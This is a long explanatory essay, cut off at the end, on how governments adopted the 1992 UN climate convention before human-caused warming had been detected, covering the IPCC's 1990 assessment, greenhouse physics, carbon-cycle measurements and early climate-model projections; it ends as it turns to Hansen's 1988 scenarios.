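# The 1992 climate convention: governments acting before human-caused warming was detected

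## The convention of 1992 and what was known when it was signed

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (the convention, or UNFCCC) is the treaty on which later global climate agreements are based, including the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Governments adopted it in New York on 9 May 1992, when scientists could not yet show from measurements that human activity had warmed the planet. Governments knew this from the first assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for them. That assessment, *Climate Change* (1990), reported that the world had warmed over the past century but that natural fluctuations might account for most of the warming. The panel judged that "unequivocal detection" of the human contribution was not likely "for a decade or more".

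The panel changed its position sooner than that, concluding in its second assessment in late 1995 that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on climate. By then the convention had been in force for more than a year and a half. The IPCC (2007) acknowledged that its 1990 report had contained little observational evidence of human influence.

The convention secretariat's public summary, *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, calls the treaty remarkable for its time because it bound states to act for human safety despite scientific uncertainty, an idea the drafters took from the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. That description is generous, since developed countries undertook only to aim at returning their emissions to 1990 levels, and developing countries accepted no limit. Still, governments agreed to the treaty before anyone had detected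 human-caused warming in the observations.

### The treaty

The convention aims to hold greenhouse gas concentrations steady at a level low enough to avoid "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system". It does not specify what temperature or concentration would be dangerous. This is typical of a framework convention, in which states agree on a goal, principles, institutions and a duty to report, and leave the harder commitments to later agreements. The parties review progress and negotiate those agreements at regular meetings of the Conference of the Parties (COP).

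Membership is practically universal, with 197 states and the European Union. The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify, in 1992. It is also the only country to announce that it wants to leave, according to the climate news site Carbon Brief in *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. The American government gave formal notice on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later, according to the United Nations (2026) depositary notice *United States of America*. The country had no official presence at the thirty-first COP in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, but Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, found American governors and members of Congress throughout the venue.

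Scientists ordinarily use the term "climate change" for a change with any cause. Boisson de Chazournes points out in *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, a legal history for the UN, that the convention defined it more narrowly, as a change that is attributed directly or indirectly to human activity and that comes on top of natural variability. In 1992 no scientific body had attributed any of the observed warming to human activity, so the treaty, read strictly, dealt with something that scientists expected but had not yet identified.

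### The IPCC and its first assessment

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency that links national weather services, and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) set up the IPCC in 1988. The IPCC's members are governments. It does no research of its own, and the scientists who write its reports assess published work. Its first chairman, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, had spent years getting scientists from different countries and disciplines to work together. According to the American Institute of Physics history *International Cooperation* (2026), he had led the organising committee of a global atmospheric research programme from 1968 to 1971, and his colleagues valued his diplomacy as much as his science.

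The UN General Assembly commissioned the first assessment on 6 December 1988, when it passed resolution 43/53 on an initiative from Malta. In the resolution, the Assembly endorsed the new panel and asked it to review the science of climate change, its social and economic impact and the possible responses, and to suggest elements for a possible future convention on climate. The Assembly described the evidence cautiously. According to the Asian Development Bank's summary in *General Assembly Resolution 43/53*, it noted "emerging evidence" that continued growth in greenhouse gases "could produce global warming".

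In its account of its own history, the IPCC credits its 1990 report with a decisive role in the creation of the convention. The report may well have played that role. The IPCC's *Timeline* (2023) records that the General Assembly noted the report's findings in December 1990 and decided that same month to start treaty negotiations. But governments were asking for the elements of a treaty before the panel had written anything. The report therefore cannot have created their interest in a treaty, though it may have strengthened that interest and given them material to work with.

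The panel divided the work among three working groups, on the science, the impacts and the response strategies. Working Group I, led by the British meteorologist John Houghton, produced the volume that covers the detection of warming. In his foreword, Houghton counted 170 contributing scientists from 25 countries and another 200 reviewers, and admitted that the group had not been able to accommodate a minority of opinions.

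Most policymakers read only the summary of an IPCC report, and governments help word it. According to an IPCC fact sheet (2024), national delegates go through the summary line by line with the scientists who drafted it, until the delegates agree on every sentence. The panel calls this "approval". The scientists make sure that each change remains consistent with the underlying chapters. Governments give the chapters themselves only "acceptance", which means that they consider the text comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not negotiated it. *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the process, describes the approval session as the last chance to shape the report in its most significant form, since the summary is the part used in ministers' speeches and in negotiations.

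The fact sheet sets out today's rules, but the practice in 1990 was broadly similar. Lead authors discussed a first draft of the summary in Edinburgh in February. A second draft then went out for wide review, including to experts whom governments had named. A plenary meeting of the working group at Windsor agreed the final version in May, with the lead authors present. That version included the sentence about "a decade or more", so governments had the warning about the limits of the evidence before they decided to negotiate, in the part of the report they were most likely to read.

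### What "not detected" meant

A handful of terms recur throughout the scientific record, and the argument about 1992 is hard to follow without them.

The *greenhouse effect* is the natural warming of the Earth's surface by certain gases in the atmosphere. Sunlight passes fairly easily through the atmosphere and warms the ground, which gives off heat as infrared radiation. The gases absorb part of that radiation and send some of it back down. The *enhanced greenhouse effect* is the extra warming from the greenhouse gases that human activity adds.

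*Radiative forcing* is a change in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it emits, measured in watts per square metre. More carbon dioxide produces a forcing, and so does a change in the sun's output. *Climate sensitivity* is how much the global mean temperature would eventually rise if carbon dioxide doubled. The full rise would take a long time because the oceans warm slowly. In 1990 the accepted range for climate sensitivity was wide, from 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

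*Natural variability* means the changes in climate that would happen without people. Some have outside causes, such as volcanic eruptions, and others arise inside the climate system as the ocean and the atmosphere exchange heat.

*Detection* and *attribution* are the terms most likely to mislead a modern reader. Detection now means showing that the climate has changed in some defined statistical sense, without giving a reason (IPCC 2007). Attribution means linking the change, or part of it, to a particular cause. In 1990 the word "detection" covered both steps. In *Detection of the Greenhouse Effect in the Observations*, a chapter of the first IPCC assessment, the climatologists Tom Wigley and Tim Barnett argued that finding a warming trend unlikely to be chance was not enough. To claim detection "in a useful and practical way", scientists also had to tie at least part of the trend to the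 enhanced greenhouse effect.

By 1990, scientists had found warming but had not been able to link it to a cause. Read in the modern sense, the 1990 statement would wrongly imply that they had not yet found any warming. The IPCC put the warming at 0.3 to 0.6 °C over the past hundred years, with the five warmest years on record all in the 1980s. This was about as much as climate models predicted, but it was also about as large as the climate's natural swings, and instrumental records were too short to show how big those swings could get.

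Natural variability might have produced most of the observed warming, or it might equally have hidden some of the human contribution. Wigley and Barnett gave the example of 1 °C of greenhouse warming partly cancelled by half a degree of natural cooling.

To arrive at their time-scale, Wigley and Barnett began with the deliberately cautious assumption that natural variability could be large enough to account for all the warming of the past century. They then supposed that a further 0.5 °C, for a total rise of 1 °C, would leave no explanation except an enhanced greenhouse effect as strong as the models predicted. If emissions kept growing and the climate was very sensitive, the world would reach that point in twelve years, in 2002. If governments imposed strict controls and the climate was not very sensitive, it would take until 2047. They called the threshold somewhat arbitrary and the dates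 almost certainly too late, because better methods than watching a single global average would give an answer earlier, and this proved correct. On these figures, the more governments did to limit emissions, the longer they would have had to wait for proof, which is a problem for anyone who would have made detection a condition of acting.

In the same summary, the IPCC said it was nevertheless certain that human emissions were substantially increasing greenhouse gas concentrations and that the increase would warm the Earth's surface further. It predicted a rise of about 0.3 °C per decade during the following century if emissions continued unchecked, faster than anything in the past 10,000 years. Wigley and Barnett also warned that the failure to detect the effect was not a sign that the theory was wrong or that the problem would not be serious. When governments signed the convention, then,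 scientists were sure of the cause, but their forecast had wide margins, and the temperature record fitted it without confirming it.

### From the first climate conference to the 1995 finding

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1979 | The WMO holds the First World Climate Conference in Geneva. |
| October 1985 | Scientists meeting at Villach, Austria, call on politicians to explore policies against human-caused climate change. |
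| June 1988 | Scientists and officials discuss the changing atmosphere and global security at a conference in Toronto. |
| 1988 | The WMO and UNEP set up the IPCC; the General Assembly endorses it on 6 December. |
| 1990 | The IPCC completes its first assessment; the Second World Climate Conference follows in Geneva in the autumn. |
| 21 December 1990 | The General Assembly creates a committee to negotiate a climate convention. |
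| February 1991 | Negotiations begin. |
| 9 May 1992 | Governments adopt the convention. |
| June 1992 | The convention opens for signature at the UN Conference on Environment and Development in Rio de Janeiro. |
| 21 March 1994 | The convention enters into force. |
| Late 1995 | The IPCC reports a discernible human influence on climate. |

According to Boisson de Chazournes, more than 140 states finished the text less than seventeen months after the General Assembly created the committee. Besides the IPCC's 1990 report, they could draw on updates to it. The IPCC asked its working groups for these in March 1991, expressly with the treaty talks in mind, and the groups finished in February 1992. The panel published the updates with the earlier summaries in *Climate Change* (1992).

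Later accounts sometimes misdescribe the early part of this history by assuming that scientists then knew what is known now. Boisson de Chazournes wrote in 2008 that scientists were warning by the mid-1980s that warming beyond natural variability was under way and was largely due to human activity. Individual scientists may have believed this, but the major reviews of the period did not go so far. Wigley and Barnett returned to three of those reviews, published between 1983 and 1986, and reported that all three found the warming consistent with the greenhouse hypothesis but concluded that nobody had yet detected the effect unequivocally. Bolin himself had edited one of the three. The scientists who called for policies at Villach in 1985 therefore did so before the effect had been unequivocally detected, as did the governments that signed at Rio seven years later with more evidence.

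If the temperature record could not justify acting in 1992, the justification had to come from the physics of greenhouse gases, the projections of climate models, the judgment of experts, or perhaps an argument about prudence that relied less on the science than any of these. Governments are now hearing warnings about artificial intelligence in which the gravest harms also lie in the future, and people who want early action sometimes cite the climate convention as a precedent. Whether it is one depends on whether the kind of justification governments had in 1992 is also available for AI.

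## Physical theory and measurements of greenhouse gases

In 1990 the IPCC was certain that more greenhouse gas would warm the Earth, based on physics that does not depend on the temperature record. Scientists knew from laboratory work which wavelengths of infrared radiation carbon dioxide absorbs, and they had measured how much of the gas the air contained. From this they could calculate how far human emissions had upset the Earth's energy balance, though calculating how the climate would respond was much harder.

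### Why added carbon dioxide warms the surface

Averaged over the year and the globe, about 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of the top of the atmosphere. The Earth reflects roughly 100 of these watts and absorbs the other 240. Over the long run it must also emit 240 watts, because a planet that absorbs more than it emits warms up, and a warmer planet emits more.

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the temperature at which this happens. A perfect emitter gives off σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸). Setting σT⁴ equal to 240 gives about 255 K, or −18 °C, which is how warm the Earth looks from space. The surface averages about 15 °C, and the difference of 33 °C is the natural greenhouse effect.

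Oxygen and nitrogen make up most of the air but do not contribute to the greenhouse effect, because they do not absorb infrared radiation. Water vapour, carbon dioxide and several rarer gases absorb infrared radiation and emit it both upwards and down to the surface. Much of the radiation that escapes to space comes from air high above the ground, which is colder than the surface and therefore emits less.

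If the amount of carbon dioxide doubled overnight, less infrared radiation would get through the air, so the radiation that escaped would come, on average, from higher and colder air. The Earth would still absorb 240 watts per square metre but emit only about 236, so it would warm until it emitted 240 again. Rising and sinking air mixes heat between the surface and the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the troposphere, so the two warm together. This is why scientists calculate radiative forcing at the top of the troposphere and not at the ground.

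### From Arrhenius to the 1967 calculation

The theory was almost a century old when governments signed the convention. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius proposed in 1896 that burning coal would add enough carbon dioxide to the air to raise the planet's temperature. The historian of physics Spencer Weart writes in *A Hyperlinked History of Climate Change Science* (2007) that this was one of many speculations about climate, and that scientists soon found what looked like good reasons to reject it.

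One of those reasons was that the carbon dioxide already in the air seemed to absorb all the radiation it could. This is nearly true at the centre of the gas's main absorption band, at a wavelength of 15 micrometres, where extra carbon dioxide has a negligible effect. Added gas has most of its effect at the edges of the band, near 13.7 and 16 micrometres, where the air is still partly transparent.

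In the 1930s the English amateur Guy Callendar argued, almost alone, that greenhouse warming was coming. His claims led a few scientists to re-examine the idea in the 1950s, using better calculations and money from military agencies that wanted to understand the weather and the seas. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated the warming effect of carbon dioxide for a whole column of air. They included the heat that convection carries upwards and the increase in moisture as air warms. They found that doubling carbon dioxide would raise the temperature by about 2 °C.

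That is not far from what scientists believed in 1990. But Weart adds that the expert groups that reviewed the question in the 1960s asked for more research and saw no need for policy. A sound theory and a plausible estimate were therefore not enough to make governments negotiate, since both existed for more than twenty years before negotiations began.

### The forcing formula

Because added carbon dioxide works mainly at the edges of its absorption band, each extra tonne has a little less effect than the one before. The IPCC expressed this in 1990 with a simple formula, which it fitted to much more detailed calculations:

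ΔF = 6.3 × ln(C / C₀)

Here ΔF is the forcing in watts per square metre, C₀ is the starting concentration of carbon dioxide, C is the new one and ln is the natural logarithm. Because the forcing is logarithmic, every doubling produces the same forcing, whether from 280 parts per million to 560 or from 400 to 800. The panel offered the formula for concentrations below 1,000 parts per million. The forcing from methane grows with the square root of its concentration, while the forcing from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases absent from the air before people made them, grows in direct proportion to their concentration.

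The air contained about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industrialisation and 353 by 1990, a ratio of 1.26. Multiplying the natural logarithm of that ratio, 0.232, by 6.3 gives a forcing of 1.46 watts per square metre. The same calculation for a doubling, where the logarithm is 0.693, gives 4.37 watts per square metre.

The panel later found that the constant was too high. *Carbon Dioxide*, a section of the IPCC's 2001 assessment, put the forcing from a doubling at 3.7 watts, 15% less than before. The main reason was that the stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere, cools when carbon dioxide increases and then sends less radiation downwards. The 1990 chapter had stated that its formulas allowed for this, but the one for carbon dioxide had not done so properly. *Total Well-Mixed Greenhouse Gas Forcing Estimate*, from the same 2001 assessment, keeps the form of the formula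 but replaces 6.3 with 5.35.

| Rise in carbon dioxide | Forcing by the 1990 formula | Forcing by the 2001 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 280 to 353 parts per million | 1.46 W/m² | 1.24 W/m² |
| 280 to 560 parts per million | 4.37 W/m² | 3.71 W/m² |

An error of this size mattered to specialists but would hardly have changed a negotiator's mind. It also did not affect the large climate models, which calculated the stratosphere's response directly. *Why the forcing from carbon dioxide scales as the logarithm*, by Romps, Seeley and Edman, still describes the forcing as approximately logarithmic.

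People were adding other greenhouse gases besides carbon dioxide. The IPCC calculated that increases in long-lived greenhouse gases between 1765 and 1990 caused a total forcing of 2.45 watts per square metre. Carbon dioxide contributed 61% of this, methane 23% (including the water vapour it forms in the stratosphere), CFCs 12% and nitrous oxide 4%. A 50% rise in carbon dioxide alone would have caused about the same forcing.

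The sum leaves out the large cooling effect of sulphur. Burning coal and oil also releases sulphur, which forms fine particles that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. The panel found the size of this effect very hard to estimate and thought it conceivable that, earlier in the century, it had been as large as the greenhouse forcing. Scientists in 1990 therefore knew the greenhouse part of the forcing fairly well, but not the total human effect on the energy balance. However, sulphur particles last at most a few weeks in the lower atmosphere, so they could not keep offsetting the effect of gases that build up for decades unless sulphur emissions kept rising too.

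### Water vapour, ice and clouds

If only the temperature changed, each degree of warming would make the Earth emit about 3.3 watts more per square metre. For this calculation, the IPCC rounded the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide to 4 watts per square metre, so the Earth would have to warm by 4 ÷ 3.3, or about 1.2 °C, to restore the balance. The same division gives about 0.4 °C for the rise in carbon dioxide to 353 parts per million. But warming also changes other things that affect the balance. Scientists call these responses feedbacks, positive if they amplify the warming and negative if they reduce it.

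Scientists understood the feedback from water vapour best. Water vapour is the most important greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, and warmer air contains more of it. In 1989 Raval and Ramanathan used satellite data to measure how its greenhouse effect changes with temperature. They found that a degree of warming raises the Earth's emission by only 2.3 watts per square metre, compared with 3.3 without the feedback, so the Earth must warm by about 1.7 °C to shed the same 4 watts. Water vapour also absorbs some sunlight, which raises the warming to 1.9 °C. The feedback therefore multiplies the original warming by about 1.6.

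Melting snow and ice also add to the warming, because they reflect sunlight and the darker land or water they expose absorbs it. In climate models, this is part of the reason the far north warms most in winter, although the stillness of the polar air in that season also contributes. The panel thought researchers needed to do more work to separate the two effects.

The main difficulty was clouds, which warm the Earth by about 31 watts per square metre by trapping infrared radiation and cool it by about 44 by reflecting sunlight. On balance they cool the planet by 13 watts. Whether clouds will offset greenhouse warming depends on how this balance shifts as the climate warms, not on the current net cooling. If the net cooling shrank only from 13 watts to 11, that would add a further 50% to the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide.

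Nobody could predict whether changes in clouds would add to warming or reduce it. Fewer clouds would let more heat escape but also let more sunlight in. Higher clouds would be colder and so would trap more heat. Clouds that held more water would reflect more sunlight, but they might also trap more heat.

A comparison of 17 climate models showed how much clouds mattered. The researchers changed the sea surface temperature by 4 °C in every model, kept the sea ice fixed and ran a permanent July, so that snow and ice had almost no influence. Under clear skies the models agreed closely, warming on average by 0.47 °C for each watt per square metre of forcing, against 0.48 °C in the calculation that used satellite measurements. With clouds included, the most sensitive model responded almost three times as strongly as the least sensitive. When modellers at the British Meteorological Office changed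 how their model treated clouds, the warming it produced for doubled carbon dioxide fell from 5.2 °C to 1.9 °C.

This largely explains why the accepted range for climate sensitivity was as wide as 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The direction of the change was not in doubt. As the IPCC explained in the introduction to its 1990 report, negative feedbacks can reduce the warming but cannot turn it into cooling. They arise only because the planet has warmed, and they weaken as the warming does.

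### What the measurements established

This theory had practical importance because carbon dioxide was increasing. The American chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring it continuously in 1958 at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The concentration was then about 315 parts per million and rising by 0.6 a year. *Greenhouse Gases and Aerosols*, by Watson, Rodhe and colleagues, the first chapter of the IPCC's scientific report, reported that by 1990 it had reached 353 and was rising by 1.8 a year. After Keeling's measurements, nobody could reasonably claim that the oceans were absorbing all the carbon dioxide that people emitted. But because the measurements began in 1958, they could not show what the concentration had been before industrialization.

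To extend Keeling's carbon dioxide record back in time, researchers measured air that had been sealed into polar ice as snow piled up and compacted. Bubbles from Siple Station in Antarctica gave a record of the past 250 years that joined up with his. Together with other Antarctic cores, they showed that the concentration was between 270 and 290 parts per million for the eight centuries before 1800. It then began to rise, and by 1990 it was 26% above its pre-industrial level.

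The carbon budget, like the timing, is evidence that human activity caused the increase in atmospheric carbon dioxide. Watson and colleagues estimated that people released about 312 billion tonnes of carbon between 1850 and 1986, about 195 billion from fossil fuels and the rest from clearing forests and other changes in land use. The air gained only about 41% of that amount. The oceans and the land must have absorbed the remainder, so over the period as a whole they cannot have been the source of the increase.

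Researchers could not account for all the carbon people released. In the 1980s, emissions were about 7 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Of this, 3.4 billion stayed in the air and, according to models, the oceans absorbed another 2 billion. That left 1.6 billion tonnes a year unaccounted for, give or take 1.4 billion. Forests may have been taking it up, perhaps because extra carbon dioxide and nitrogen helped them grow, but researchers had not been able to verify this. They therefore could not be sure how long the uptake would continue.

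A much longer core, from the Soviet station Vostok in Antarctica, covered 160,000 years and a full cycle of ice age and warm period. Carbon dioxide was never as high in that record as it was in 1990. In the coldest part of the last ice age, it was between 180 and 200 parts per million. Scientists could therefore rule out that the modern level was an ordinary part of the glacial cycle. They were less able to rule out earlier short spikes, because the ice takes between ten and a thousand years to seal off its air, so each sample is an average over that time.

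In the Vostok core, carbon dioxide and polar temperature also rose and fell closely together. Arrhenius had suspected a link between carbon dioxide and the ice ages, and some eighty years after he wrote, glaciologists in Grenoble found that ice-age air contained less carbon dioxide. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *From the discovery of the greenhouse effect to the IPCC* treats this finding as confirmation of his prediction, but it does not show that the lower carbon dioxide caused the cold. Watson and colleagues judged that carbon dioxide might have contributed a substantial part of the change in climate, but not the major part, and that shifts in ocean circulation and marine life had probably altered the carbon dioxide. Climate sensitivity therefore cannot be estimated correctly from the two curves alone.

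Evidence of a different kind came from the neighbouring planets. The IPCC compared the temperature each planet would have without greenhouse gases with the temperature it actually has:

| Planet | Surface pressure (Earth = 1) | Main greenhouse gases | Without greenhouse effect | Observed | Greenhouse warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 90 | over 90% carbon dioxide | −46 °C | 477 °C | 523 °C |
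| Earth | 1 | about 0.04% carbon dioxide, 1% water vapour | −18 °C | 15 °C | 33 °C |
| Mars | 0.007 | over 80% carbon dioxide | −57 °C | −47 °C | 10 °C |

Venus shows that the greenhouse effect is real. It is hotter than the Earth, but without its greenhouse effect it would be colder, despite being nearer the sun, because its bright clouds reflect most of the sunlight. Venus is a poor guide, however, to what happens when carbon dioxide rises from 0.028% of the Earth's air to 0.035%, because it has ninety times the pressure and no oceans. The American Institute of Physics' *Venus & Mars* (2025) notes more generally that scientists cannot test a planet as they would a lump of material in a laboratory, and that they have only one Earth to study.

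### Why delay makes the later cuts larger

The measurements also gave governments a reason not to wait. Watson and colleagues put the time the total amount of carbon dioxide in the air takes to fall, after people have added to it, at between 50 and 200 years. A single molecule stays in the air for only about four years before a plant takes it up or it dissolves in the sea, but the plants and the sea give carbon dioxide back almost as fast. The surface of the ocean absorbs carbon quickly but passes it on to the deep water slowly. If people released a large pulse of carbon dioxide, half of the excess would be gone after about 50 years and the next quarter after roughly another 250, and about 15% would remain in the air.

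Greenhouse gases build up in the air when people emit them faster than natural processes remove them. To hold concentrations steady, people would have had to cut emissions to what the oceans and the land could absorb. The IPCC calculated that this meant immediate cuts of more than 60% for carbon dioxide, 70% or more for nitrous oxide and the main CFCs, and 15 to 20% for methane, which lasts only about ten years in the air.

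Watson and colleagues used a simple model of the carbon cycle to show what different choices in 1990 would lead to:

| Emissions of carbon dioxide after 1990 | Concentration in 2050 | Concentration in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop completely | 331 ppm | 324 ppm |
| Stay constant | about 450 ppm | about 520 ppm |
| Grow by 2% a year | 575 ppm | 1,330 ppm |

Even if carbon dioxide emissions had fallen by 2% every year from 1990, the concentration would have kept rising for several decades. The exact numbers depended on how a model treated the missing carbon. With constant emissions, a model in which the land absorbed some of it gave about 415 parts per million in 2050, while a more elaborate ocean model gave 480. But in all the models the concentration rose even with constant emissions, and the longer emissions grew, the deeper the cuts had to be to stabilize the concentration at any given level.

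Greenhouse gases would go on accumulating while governments waited for the temperature record to settle the matter, and nobody could remove them quickly afterwards. This is a strong argument against waiting, though it is much stronger for carbon dioxide than for methane, whose concentration adjusts within a few decades. It also depends on there being a concentration that the world should not exceed. The IPCC made this condition explicit, saying that earlier cuts are more effective if such levels exist. Physics could not determine the level, and the convention did not specify one.

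In 1992, governments could tell from theory and gas measurements that adding greenhouse gases would warm the planet, and roughly by how much. Doubling carbon dioxide would cause a little over 1 °C of warming before feedbacks and closer to 2 °C once water vapour was included, though clouds could change that figure substantially. Governments could not tell from this evidence how soon the warming would come, because that depended on how fast the oceans took up heat. They also could not tell which regions would dry out or how much damage would follow. To estimate the pace and regional pattern of warming, scientists had to simulate the winds, oceans and clouds together on a computer.

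## Computer model projections and how they turned out

The IPCC's 1990 forecast of how fast the world would warm began with analysts' scenarios for future emissions, from which scientists calculated greenhouse gas concentrations and radiative forcing. Large models of the atmosphere estimated how much warming would eventually result, and a much simpler model of the ocean estimated its timing. The published temperature curves came from the simple model because computers were then too slow to run a full model of the atmosphere and ocean for many scenarios.

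### Four scenarios for emissions

The working group on policy responses asked the United States and the Netherlands to draw up scenarios reaching to 2100. All four assume the same economic growth and a world population that approaches 10.5 billion. They differ in technology and environmental controls, as the IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* sets out in an annex:

| Scenario | Main assumptions | Average warming over the following century |
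|---|---|---|
| A, "Business-as-Usual" | Energy depends heavily on coal, tropical forests run out, and only some countries carry out the Montreal Protocol | about 0.3 °C per decade |
| B | Natural gas displaces some coal, efficiency improves greatly and deforestation reverses | about 0.2 °C per decade |
| C | Renewables and nuclear power expand after 2050, and countries phase out CFCs | just above 0.1 °C per decade |
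| D | Renewables and nuclear power expand before 2050, halving carbon dioxide emissions from their 1985 level by mid-century | about 0.1 °C per decade |

Scenario A assumes that governments do little or nothing to limit emissions. Its emissions did not look exaggerated at the time. When the working group added up countries' own forecasts, carbon dioxide and methane emissions in 2025 came out 10 to 20% higher than in Scenario A.

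The next step, converting emissions to concentrations, involved uncertainty that the smooth curves don't show. For Scenario A, estimates from the carbon models differed by almost a factor of two on how much carbon dioxide the air would gain between 1990 and 2070, which meant a spread of about 50% in the added forcing. The IPCC used only its best estimate for each gas to project warming, so its published range for future warming excludes this uncertainty. The range also excludes any extra carbon dioxide or methane that warming itself might release.

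### How the ocean delays the warming

A general circulation model divides the atmosphere into boxes and applies the laws of physics to the air, heat and moisture that pass between them. Clouds are smaller than the boxes, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas. They estimated the effect of doubled carbon dioxide by running a model for a few simulated decades at the existing concentration, running it again at twice that concentration, and comparing the average climates. Most of these runs included only a shallow ocean without currents, which let the model settle quickly. The runs produced between 1.9 and 5.2 °C of warming. The panel kept the accepted range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C for climate sensitivity and chose 2.5 °C as its best estimate.

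These runs show the final temperature but not how long the warming takes. A chapter of the first assessment, *Time-Dependent Greenhouse-Gas-Induced Climate Change* by Bretherton, Bryan and Woods, describes the simple model used to estimate the timing. It has a single temperature for the whole surface of the globe and a layered ocean, with a top layer 70 metres deep. Water sinks in a small polar region and rises everywhere else at 4 metres a year, while mixing carries heat downwards against the flow. The model cannot calculate the climate sensitivity, so the modeller has to supply it.

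The added energy from greenhouse gases goes to two places. Some of it escapes to space as the surface warms and emits more, and the ocean stores the rest. Both flows grow in proportion to the warming so far. In a very sensitive climate, however, each degree of warming sends less extra heat to space, so the ocean takes a larger share and the surface lags further behind its eventual temperature. For forcing that rises steadily until carbon dioxide has doubled after 70 years, a short formula comes within about a percentage point of the chapter's figures:

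share of the eventual warming reached = 1 / (1 + 0.2 × S)

Here S is the climate sensitivity in degrees, and 0.2 represents how readily the ocean takes up heat. When carbon dioxide doubles, the world has reached about 77% of its eventual warming, or 1.2 °C, if S is 1.5 °C, and only 52%, or 2.3 °C, if S is 4.5 °C. The most sensitive climate in the accepted range would eventually warm three times as much as the least sensitive, but only twice as much by the time carbon dioxide doubles. Scientists could therefore forecast the next few decades more precisely than their disagreement about sensitivity would suggest. However, even if early warming was modest, much more could follow without any further rise in carbon dioxide.

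Bretherton and colleagues compared this simple model with one of the few full simulations then available. In that simulation, Stouffer, Manabe and Bryan coupled an atmosphere to an ocean with currents and raised carbon dioxide by 1% a year. When the concentration had doubled, the full model had reached 58% of its eventual warming of 4 °C, and the simple model 55%. The agreement was encouraging because the simple model's ocean settings came from earlier work, not from a fit to this run. But the agreement was only between two models, which treated extra heat in the ocean in much the same way.

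### The forecast

Under Scenario A, with the best estimate of climate sensitivity, global mean temperature would rise about 1 °C above its 1990 level by 2025 and 3 °C before 2100. The projected rate was 0.3 °C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5 °C. For 1990 to 2030, Bretherton and colleagues projected a rise of 0.7 to 1.5 °C, with a best estimate of 1.1 °C.

In the IPCC's projections, emission controls made little difference to warming at first. The panel expected about 0.2 °C of warming per decade for the first few decades even if emissions of every greenhouse gas were held at the 1990 level. It also calculated that, under Scenario A, the gases already in the air in 2030 would commit the world to a further 0.9 °C of warming, of which only 0.2 °C would appear by 2050. Governments would therefore have had to wait a long time to see the effect of their climate policies on temperature.

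Sea level would respond more slowly still. Under Scenario A, the panel expected it to rise by about 6 cm per decade (range 3 to 10 cm), reaching 20 cm by 2030 and 65 cm by the end of the 21st century. Most of the rise would come from seawater expanding as it warmed and from melting glaciers. Even if greenhouse gas concentrations stopped growing in 2030, sea level would rise as much between 2030 and 2100 as it had between 1990 and 2030.

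The panel was most confident in its forecast of the global average and least confident about rain and soil moisture, which matter to farmers. It made regional estimates for five large areas. By 2030, it expected summer soils to hold 15 to 20% less moisture in central North America and 15 to 25% less in southern Europe. It had low confidence in these figures, and the models did not produce consistent soil moisture estimates for Australia.

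### How modellers tested the models, and the weaknesses they admitted

The IPCC acknowledged that nobody could check a climate forecast the next day, as forecasters can with the weather, and offered less direct reasons for confidence in the models. Given the observed sea temperatures, atmospheric models reproduced the main rain belts and storm tracks, the contrast between summer and winter, and much of the variation from one winter to the next. They also reproduced important features of the last ice age, which is a better test because the climate then was so different. But every model made significant errors over areas less than about 2,000 km across.

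When modellers coupled the atmosphere to a realistic ocean, the combined model drifted away from the present climate even with constant carbon dioxide, because the separate models gave substantially different values for the heat and moisture crossing the sea surface. Modellers stopped the drift by adding a fixed correction for each place and season, which Bretherton and colleagues called "nonphysical and disconcertingly large". The modellers argued that the same correction went into runs with and without rising carbon dioxide, so it should cancel out in the difference between them. That works only while the simulated ocean stays close to today's, and Bretherton and colleagues conceded that nobody had a quantitative rule for how close it had to be.

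The forecast also did not match the past century's warming very well. Bretherton and colleagues' best estimates were 2.0 °C of warming between 1765 and 2030 and 1.1 °C between 1990 and 2030, which implies about 0.9 °C before 1990. The measured warming over the previous hundred years was only 0.3 to 0.6 °C, though the periods differ and natural variability or sulphur particles might have hidden part of the effect. Still, the panel noted that if greenhouse gases alone had caused the observed rise, climate sensitivity would be near the bottom of the models' range.

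The panel acknowledged gaps in the models. Clouds and carbon uptake were the familiar problems, but oceanographers also disagreed about how deep water returns to the surface, which affects how long the deep ocean holds heat. Ice sheets added little to the central forecast of sea level but accounted for much of its uncertainty. The panel thought a major outflow of ice from West Antarctica was unlikely within a century, though the vulnerable part of the ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. It also noted that no one had predicted the ozone hole over Antarctica.

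It expressed hope that faster computers and better measurements would narrow these uncertainties over the next 10 to 15 years. It nevertheless claimed "substantial confidence" that models could predict the broad features of climate change. Given the evidence it presented, that confidence was reasonable for the prediction that land would warm faster than sea and for a rough global rate of warming, but not for much more.

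### Hansen's 1988 projections and the 1992 supplement

The best-known forecast before the IPCC's came from NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, whose director, James Hansen, presented it to the US Senate in June 1988. Hansen, Fung and colleagues (1988), in *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies*, used a general circulation model with grid boxes of 8 degrees of latitude by 10 of longitude. They started it in 1958, gave it the measured or estimated changes in greenhouse gases up to the 1980s, and then ran three scenarios, whose letters are unrelated to the IPCC's. In Scenario A, emissions keep growing exponentially. In B, greenhouse gases grow more slowly and linearly, and in C, emissions fall so fast that the forcing stops rising after 2000. They called B perhaps the most plausible.

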